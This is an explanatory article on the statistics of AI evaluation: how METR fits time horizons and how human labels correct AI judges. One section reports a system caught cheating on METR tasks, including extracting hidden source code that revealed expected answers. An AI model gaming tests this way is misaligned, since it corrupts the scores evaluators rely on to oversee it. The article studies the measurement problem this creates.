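For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 71 minutes, close to the value from METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. With a slope of 0.9 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about two and a half hours.

The 80% horizon is calculated from h and β, which determine the whole curve, rather than measured separately. In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa points out that improving on very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks.

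METR chooses h and β by maximising

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where S is the share of successful attempts at a task and w is one divided by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For confidence intervals, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

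These intervals account for chance in which tasks the suite contains, but not for errors in the task lengths or in the shape of the curve.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post by the LessWrong user shash42, objected that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. The best systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of that length. Most were hacking contests or machine-learning problems, and their descriptions were public. A developer could train a system on similar problems, perhaps without thinking of METR, and one or two more successes would noticeably raise the system's horizon.

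An evaluator who distrusts the curve can group tasks by length and report the success rate in each group. This requires no assumption about how success declines with length, but the estimate is imprecise when a group has few tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a system shows this pattern on 14 tasks of about two hours, with eight attempts at each, and passes half of its attempts at the mixed ones. Its success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from 28% to 72%. More attempts would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the group. Even if the slope were known to be 0.6, this interval would be compatible with horizons from 25 minutes to nearly 10 hours.

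METR's intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction. They are narrower because the curve also uses results on much shorter and much longer tasks, which makes the horizon sensitive to those results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks between one and two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. Most of those six were hacking contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model for them. If each task counts as one trial, the exact binomial interval for zero successes in six trials is 0% to 46%, so this group alone only just establishes that the success rate was below half.

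The post's other criticism is that horizons may add little information beyond overall accuracy. shash42 recovered METR's exponential trend using only each system's accuracy, the task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7. To see why this works, suppose the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 16 hours (960 minutes), and a system passes every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. A system with accuracy A then has a horizon of 960^A minutes. Accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% give horizons of about 31, 62 and 122 minutes, so every 10 points of accuracy roughly doubles the horizon.

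A METR employee who replied to the post gave much the same explanation. Task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale, and overall scores have risen at a fairly steady rate. When the employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in log length, the line often fitted badly, but the horizons still grew exponentially. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve and has more to do with the conversion from accuracy to hours. Another reader noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% overall and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon. This is a good reason not to treat twice the horizon as twice the capability. One of METR's researchers agreed that it should not feel like twice the capability to users, and guessed that doubling a system's horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

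Accuracy can substitute for a time horizon only if systems generally succeed less often on longer tasks. Grouped success rates mostly support this assumption. In the discussion under the post, a reader recalculated the relationship between task length and average success without the shortest tasks, which take people seconds. The slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained by length fell from 83% to 51%. Part of that drop is expected, because any predictor explains less when its range is narrower.

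Another reply used local linear regression instead of the logistic curve. Its interval for each system's horizon included every task length at which the data could not rule out a 50% success rate. These intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because tasks of very different lengths no longer affected the estimate, but the trend was similar. The long-run trend thus seems to depend little on the logistic curve, though an individual system's horizon depends on it more. None of these replies addresses the concern about gaming. If a developer has trained a system on tasks like METR's, the system's success rates will overstate its general ability with or without a fitted curve.

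### Why easy tasks move the estimate for hard ones

By early 2026, the best systems could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In the METR note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry examined how much the estimates then depended on how the data were analysed. In one test, he counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as passes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

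This happens because maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives an easy task a 99.9% chance of success, one failure adds log(0.001) = −6.9 to the total being maximised. If the curve gives it 98%, the same failure adds only −3.9. Capable systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, so fitting the curve lowers the predicted success rates on those tasks, which a smaller slope can do. With a horizon of 12 hours, the predicted success rate on a one-minute task is 99.7% if the slope is 0.9 and 98.1% if it is 0.6.

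A smaller slope also changes what results on longer tasks imply. Suppose a system passes 70% of three-hour tasks. The curve through that point reaches 50% at

h = 3 × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β) hours,

which is 7.7 hours for a slope of 0.9 and 12.3 hours for a slope of 0.6. With many tasks well beyond the horizon, failures on them would hold the curve down, because a flat curve predicts too many successes there. Claude Opus 4.6 had few such tasks and none over 30 hours. For every other system that Barry tested, the same change to the short tasks had no substantial effect on the 50% horizon.

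This is a practical case of a misspecified model converging to the best overall approximation. The fit balances errors across the whole suite, but readers of METR's chart care about one point near the suite's edge.

A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on β² (regularisation), which pulled every slope towards zero. The flatter slopes tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, and to lower 80% horizons generally. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

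### Other curves

Barry then tried other ways of fitting the results. Some keep a definite formula but make surprising failures less influential:

- a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted chance by 0.995, so that no task is ever a certainty;
- a Cauchy curve, which predicts a 5% failure rate at a point where a logistic curve on the same scale predicts 0.25%;
- a beta-binomial version of the ceiling model, which lets repeated attempts at a task share a chance of success that differs from the prediction;
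- least squares instead of maximum likelihood, which limits the penalty for any one failure.

He also tried a Weibull survival curve, which models the probability of reaching a given task length without failing, and several non-parametric methods, which don't assume a fixed formula. The simplest averages the success rates of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Others fit straight lines to tasks of similar length or require only that the success rate never rises with task length.

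For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's curve, most methods gave a 50% horizon that was up to 35% lower and an 80% horizon that was higher. Barry found that estimates from reasonable choices generally stayed within METR's confidence interval, which Lee (2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

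Barry compared the methods by cross-validation, leaving out one family of tasks at a time. A logistic curve with the same slope for all systems did best on both of his measures of error. He had first tried partial pooling, which pulls each system's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as he made the pull stronger. The real differences between slopes therefore seem small compared with the noise in estimating them.

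A common slope is therefore probably the better default, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of roughly 8.4 hours. But several other methods, including METR's own, predicted nearly as well. Cross-validation also averages errors over the whole suite, whereas the strongest systems' horizons depend on the few longest tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon without assuming a particular curve. Let p(t) be a system's success rate on a task drawn at random from those of length t. Its 50% horizon is the length at which p(t) equals one half. This definition requires only that success declines with length, and a logistic curve is one way to estimate the horizon. Using 26 systems, they confirmed that a slope common to all systems predicts better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They then replaced log t in the formula with a flexible function f(log t), also common to all of them.

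The fitted function is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a two-minute one. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two steps look equal on METR's chart. The flexible curve had lower estimated error than the common-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Much of the reduction in error came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The fitted curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the better fit does little to settle the most disputed estimates.

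A second model by Nguyen and Fithian gives each task its own difficulty, which human time predicts only partly, and allows repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. If attempts were independent, as METR's likelihood assumes, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. The abilities estimated by this model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the model's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring ability on an item response scale. That would make METR's hours somewhat misleading in the flat region, where ability and human time do not correspond closely, even if its ranking of systems is sound.

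### Which tasks, and how long they take

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, changes most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

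There is little evidence that the gap arose because Claude Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised RE-Bench material. The model also does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. Barry suspects that the gap only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, neither 12 hours nor 7 is the correct figure, and a suite with a different mix of long tasks would give another.

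The task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four successful human times reduces the factor to about 1.6. But Kwa notes that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so the lengths are least certain for the tasks that matter most in evaluating the best systems.

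Random errors in task length can bias the estimated horizon. METR is especially likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it records as longest. If a task recorded as 16 hours really takes eight, a success on it raises the estimated horizon too much. Errors also weaken the measured relationship between length and success, and Barry finds that they consistently lower 80% horizons. Grouping tasks by length removes the need to fit a curve, but length errors still matter because an error of a factor of three can put a task in the wrong group.

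Barry tried two corrections. The first caps every task length at eight hours, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The second, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds random error to the lengths, measures the effect on the horizon and extrapolates back to zero error. According to the fitted trend, doubling the error variance would multiply Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about 1.57. Dividing its horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes by 1.57 gives a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The table shows the 50% horizons for several curves, in hours. Barry reports the effect of the correction as a percentage, from which the uncorrected figures for all curves except METR's are calculated.

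| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| With reliability ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

The corrected estimates agree much better with one another, which suggests that the curves differed partly in how they responded to errors in length. However, the correction is a weak extrapolation. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase. He cannot rule out a true reduction of between 0% and 60%.

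Some choices about how to measure human time are conventions that more data can't settle. Kwa says that using the ordinary mean of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise average task lengths by about 25%. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also raise them, but hiring top engineers would lower them.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unlike real software work and that METR timed too few people, who were not a representative sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. These criticisms apply to a plain success rate as much as to a fitted horizon, because both describe only tasks like the ones in the suite.

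### When a system cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public system it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

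- as failures, METR's standard practice, 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours);
- left out, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours);
- as successes, more than 270 hours.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The third estimate is at least nine times as long as the longest task in the suite. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The three scores have different estimands. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system completes tasks within the rules, given how it actually behaves. Counting it as success measures how often the system gets a passing score by any means. An evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities may instead want to know how often the system could complete the tasks if cheating were impossible. Excluding the attempts with cheating measures this only if those attempts resemble the others. They probably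 don't, because a system has more reason to cheat on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

The disagreement is about what counts as a success, so a better curve would not help. Plain success rates have the same problem, but they show how large it is. An evaluator could report, for example, that the success rate on eight-hour tasks is between 40% and 80%, depending on how it counts cheating. When the logistic curve converts that range into hours, a modest difference in success on a few long tasks becomes a factor of more than 20 in the horizon. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can change how often a system cheats. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the system was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones in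 software and research tasks.

### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a system passes more than half of even the longest tasks, grouped success rates show that its horizon is probably longer than those tasks, but not how much longer. Any specific figure then comes from extending the curve beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

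The existing data also can't reliably measure horizons at very high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. The logistic formula will produce a 99% horizon from the existing data, but the result would depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on observed failures.

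Uncertainty about individual horizons affects the long-run trend less. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 1.5 in the latest one is equivalent to about two months of progress. That hardly changes a trend in which horizons have grown from seconds to hours over several years. Such an error matters much more when judging whether progress has recently accelerated, because errors in the lengths of long tasks affect mainly the newest systems. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with this point, and Lee likewise says the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

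METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evidence on capabilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and shows continued exponential progress in some capabilities.

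Longer tasks should again produce failures on both sides of the horizon. They also make the curve more dependent on estimated task lengths, because it is rarely practical to time several people on a task that takes weeks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly linear relationship between log human time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than a day. There could be another flat stretch like the one between two and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability would look like a large jump in horizon.

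The November update also included open-ended tasks on which systems did worse. METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. That result is a plain count of human judgements and required no curve or estimate of how long the task takes humans.

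## AI judges corrected with human labels

METR's staff could read every evaluation design, but few organisations can have people score tens of thousands of outputs. Many evaluators therefore use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, and have people label only a small sample. The judge can score every output cheaply, but it makes mistakes, and collecting more of its scores does not remove them. Evaluators can use the human labels to correct for these mistakes, but the correction methods make quite different assumptions about where the labels came from.

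### Four estimates of one failure rate

Suppose a model fails on 30% of its outputs. The judge catches 90% of the failures and clears 80% of the good outputs. Let p be the true failure rate, c the share of failures the judge catches and s the share of good outputs it clears. The share of outputs that the judge flags is then

q = cp + (1 − s)(1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.41.

The raw judge average is q, which equals p only if false alarms and missed failures cancel. Here the false alarms add 14 points and the missed failures remove 3. The raw average also understates differences between models, because each extra point of true failure adds only c + s − 1 = 0.7 points to q. The quantity c + s − 1 is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

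An evaluator who uses only human labels reports h, the share of the labelled sample that people score as failures. This requires the sample to be drawn at random from the model's outputs and the human scores to be correct. With 100 labels, the standard error is √(0.21/100) = 0.046.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator solves the equation for q to recover p:

p̂ = (q + s − 1) / (c + s − 1) = (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30.

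Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. The evaluator estimates c and s from the labelled sample. This estimator is model-based and relies on c and s being the same for the labelled outputs as for the outputs under evaluation. The two sets of outputs can have different failure rates or even come from different models.

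Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a model-assisted estimator with the judge's verdicts as the predictions. Let g be the share of the labelled sample that the judge flags. The estimate is

p̂ = h + λ(q − g).

If the labelled sample contains a smaller share of flagged outputs than the full set, it probably contains a smaller share of failures too, so the method raises the estimate. The original method sets the weight λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, tunes λ to minimise the variance. The method assumes that the labelled sample is a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. In that case q and g have the same expected value, and any λ chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Tuning λ on the same labels adds only the small bias described earlier.

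### When the error rates change

Now suppose the developer builds a new model that also fails 30% of the time, but its style causes more false alarms, so the judge clears only 70% of its good outputs. The judge flags 0.27 + 0.21 = 48% of the outputs. An evaluator who reuses the old error rates estimates a failure rate of (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.40 and concludes that the new model fails a third more often than the old one.

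Prediction-powered inference avoids this error if people label some of the new model's outputs. Suppose they label 100 and find 28 failures, while the judge flags 45 of the same 100. With a weight of 0.5, which is close to optimal here, the estimate is 0.28 + 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.45) = 0.295. The evaluator does not need to know that the judge's error rates have changed.

Without fresh labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimator can be the better choice. Suppose another new model fails 50% of the time and the judge's error rates have not changed, so the judge flags 55%. Rogan–Gladen with the old labels gives (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.50, which is correct. The old labels on their own give 0.30, and prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 0.44 with a weight of 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour Rogan–Gladen for this reason. They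 simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and labelled sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

That simulation held the judge's error rates constant. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that evaluators usually apply the same judge and the same prompt to both sets. But a judge with fixed instructions can still make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's, as in the example.

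### One formula with different weights

When the error rates come from the same labelled sample as h and g, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the same form as prediction-powered inference. Within that sample, g = ch + (1 − s)(1 − h), so h = (g + s − 1)/J. Subtracting this from the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

p̂ = h + (1/J)(q − g).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this identity to show that when prediction-powered inference is applied with another model's labels, it is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

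The methods therefore differ only in λ, and a single expression gives their variances. With unlimited verdicts, the variance per human label is

p(1 − p) − 2λp(1 − p)J + λ²q(1 − q),

which in the example is 0.21 − 0.294λ + 0.2419λ². The last column of the table shows how many plain human labels each label is worth when it comes from the model under evaluation.

| Estimate | Weight λ | Standard error, 100 labels | Worth of each label |
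|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.61 | 0.035 | 1.74 |
| Prediction-powered, original | 1 | 0.040 | 1.33 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 0.053 | 0.74 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates but does not directly use the failure rate in the labelled sample, which is an unbiased estimate of p. For the new model, on which the judge raises more false alarms, the tuned method makes each label worth 1.43 labels instead of 1.74.

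Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that even the original prediction-powered estimator has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. In the formula above, the variance is a parabola in λ. With unlimited verdicts, it is lowest when λ equals the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among cleared ones, here 0.66 − 0.05 = 0.61. This difference cannot exceed 1, and 1/J is at least 1, so the original estimator's weight of 1 is closer to the best weight than Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1/J.

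Chen and colleagues also showed that, for pass/fail scores, the tuned estimator has the lowest variance possible in large samples and matches maximum likelihood for a model with three parameters, p, c and s. The two methods can match, even though only maximum likelihood appears to rely on a model of the judge, because that model can describe any pattern of human scores and judge verdicts. A score and a verdict can combine in only four ways, and three numbers are enough to describe any four probabilities that sum to 1. With a random labelled sample, the model therefore cannot be misspecified.

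The equivalence no longer holds when the judge gives ratings, say from one to three. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, human scores rose unevenly with the judge's rating. All the corrected intervals still had roughly the right coverage, but the narrowest came from a method that estimated the average human score for each rating.

The simulations with pass/fail scores used data sets of 2,000 outputs, of which people had labelled about 20, 100 or 200. Tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from the original prediction-powered method. When the judge correctly classified only 60% of failures and 60% of good outputs, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned ones.

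The researchers then used real votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and kept a random 10% of the votes as labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the tuned 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. In three of the six cases, intervals around the raw judge average never contained the true win rate.

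These results support tuning, but they don't show that the judges were worth using. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the tuned ones. Both judges were weak on this task, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. Even at 0.46, a human label combined with the judge is worth only about 1.3 labels used alone.

### The factor-of-two limit

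Tuned prediction-powered inference does best when the judge's verdicts are closely correlated with the truth. If ρ is that correlation, each label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

plain labels, and reaches this value only with unlimited verdicts. In the running example, ρ² is 0.425, which gives the 1.74 in the table. With 100 labels and 900 further verdicts, the figure is 1.62. Reducing the number of labels tenfold would take a correlation of at least 0.95.

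Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased estimator can exceed this limit using only a random labelled sample and additional pass/fail verdicts. They also considered a developer evaluating a new model that is better than any available judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the new model succeeds, the squared correlation ρ² is at most 0.5, so each label is worth at most two without the judge.

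A short calculation shows where the two comes from. Let b be the evaluated model's success rate, so that one human label has variance b(1 − b). Let R be the chance that an output is good given the judge's verdict. Once the verdict is known, the variance that remains is E[R(1 − R)] on average, and only human labels can reduce it. Now suppose the evaluator replaces each verdict with the probability R. The average probability given to the true outcome is

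E[R² + (1 − R)²] = 1 − 2E[R(1 − R)].

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's agreement rate is between one half and b, this average is also at most b. Rearranging gives

E[R(1 − R)] ≥ (1 − b)/2 ≥ b(1 − b)/2.

At least half of the original variance therefore remains, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

In the running example, the judge agrees with the truth more often (83%) than the model succeeds (70%), so the factor-of-two limit does not apply. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε at most 1, each label is worth at most 2/ε. Here that is 2/(0.17/0.30) = 3.5, about twice the actual value of 1.74. If the same judge evaluates a model that fails 10% of the time, the judge's agreement rate of 81% is below the model's success rate of 90%, so the factor-of-two limit applies, and each label is worth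 1.29.

The researchers measured the best possible saving on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below it, except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test with expert comparisons of six models, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it.

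They also tried replacing yes/no verdicts with probabilities, scoring each answer in this MMLU test by the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave it. This increased every saving, but the factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and was only slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

The limit applies only when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. A judge that can run a program against a set of tests may be far more reliable than the model that wrote the program, and the saving can then be much larger. Dorner and colleagues make the same exception for tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. The limit also covers only unbiased estimators that learn the judge's error rates from the labels, so it does not rule out larger savings from methods that use other information or accept some bias.

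### High agreement and wrong rankings

Developers often defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, for example, matched expert judgements 85% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that such agreement is weak evidence that the judge will rank models correctly.

If a judge agrees with the truth at rate r, its average can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r, because all of its mistakes may be in the same direction. That direction can differ between two models, so in the worst case the raw averages reliably rank the models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 points. Ranking models two points apart would take more than 99% agreement on each model. The judge's biases on the two models will often be more alike than this worst case assumes, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they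 are.

Rankings can reverse even when the judge is good. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model receives credit only for wrong answers. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although A answered 85 questions correctly and B answered 95.

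In a partly artificial test on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues changed some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to correct ones, creating a series of strictly better models. Ranking these models with GPT-4's answers, which were 84% correct, badly distorted their order. The ranking was also distorted, though less severely, when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten real models with the highest MMLU scores.

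High agreement between a judge and human labels does not guarantee that an evaluator will need fewer human labels. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its outputs, the judge agrees with the human labels on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of outputs. The judge's average is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, but its verdicts have zero correlation with the human labels, so an evaluator who could not be sure the judge was unbiased would need as many human labels as without it.

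### When a corrected judge beats human labels

Lee and colleagues asked when an evaluator with a fixed number of human labels should use them to correct a judge instead of averaging them. They answered this for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a judge catches failures and clears good outputs at the same rate a, the corrected judge has the lower variance when

p(1 − p) ≥ a(1 − a) / (2a − 1)².

This assumes unlimited verdicts and a large labelled sample. Even at p = 0.5, the most favourable failure rate, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time to help. With a = 0.90, it helps only when the failure rate is between 17% and 83%, and with a = 0.95, between 6% and 94%.

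They estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another test of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it.

The comparison is unfavourable to judges because it uses the weakest correction in the table. With fresh labels, tuned prediction-powered inference is never worse than the human average in large samples, however poor the judge is. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when labels already exist and the evaluator cannot afford new ones. The alternatives are then the raw judge average or another estimate based on old labels.

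Lee and colleagues also tested their confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena votes for six models. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the human votes on a random 10% of each model's comparisons served as labels. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of 100 random splits. This supports the interval formula, but each model had its own labels, so the test does not show how well a correction transfers from one model to another.

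### Putting limits on the judge's errors

Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would be very valuable. In the running example, tuned prediction-powered inference makes 100 labels and 900 further verdicts worth about 160 plain labels. If the evaluator knew c and s exactly, the same data would be worth about 480.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to try to get part of this gain. The method fits the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keeps each error rate within an interval calculated from the labelled sample. For instance, if the judge caught 27 of 30 labelled failures, the method restricts c to a 75% Bayesian interval, from 0.81 to 0.94. The intervals narrow as the number of labels grows.

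To study the risk of bias, Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at assumed values. Suppose the evaluator assumes a false-alarm rate of 25% when the true rate is 20%, and has nine further judge verdicts for every human label. By their formulas, the estimated failure rate is then about 4 points too low. Fixing the error rates still gives a smaller mean squared error than ordinary maximum likelihood up to about 55 labels, but a larger one after that. The formulas also show that when failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate does more harm than a wrong catch rate, because almost all outputs are then good.

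The researchers tested the interval version on two real data sets. On Jigsaw, a collection of toxic online comments, they estimated a small classifier's error rate. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. On both, the constrained method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned prediction-powered estimator, and the gains were largest when labels were few. A 9% reduction is equivalent to about 10% more labels.

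The gain is small, probably because the intervals come from the same labels that the likelihood uses, so they add no outside knowledge. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this reuse. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce. Unlike the constraints, the judge's confidence adds information about individual outputs, even if its stated probabilities are poorly calibrated.

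### Comparing two models with one set of labels

Fiedler examined what happens when an evaluator corrects two models' scores with labels from only one of them. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference between models A and B is

(q_A − q_B) / J,

where q_A and q_B are the shares of each model's outputs that the judge flags. Any difference in how the judge treats the two models enters the numerator, and dividing by J enlarges it. In the running example, ten extra false alarms per 100 good outputs add 7 points to the new model's flagged share. Dividing by 0.7 turns these into a false difference of 10 points. With a J of 0.3, the false difference would be 23 points.

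The case study used MMLU-Pro questions in several subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were given the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answer, and assessed whether it led to the correct answer. Because the questions have answer keys, Fiedler could compare the estimates with the true accuracies. The labels came from a random third of the questions. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

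| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge average | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from both | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, labels from both | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

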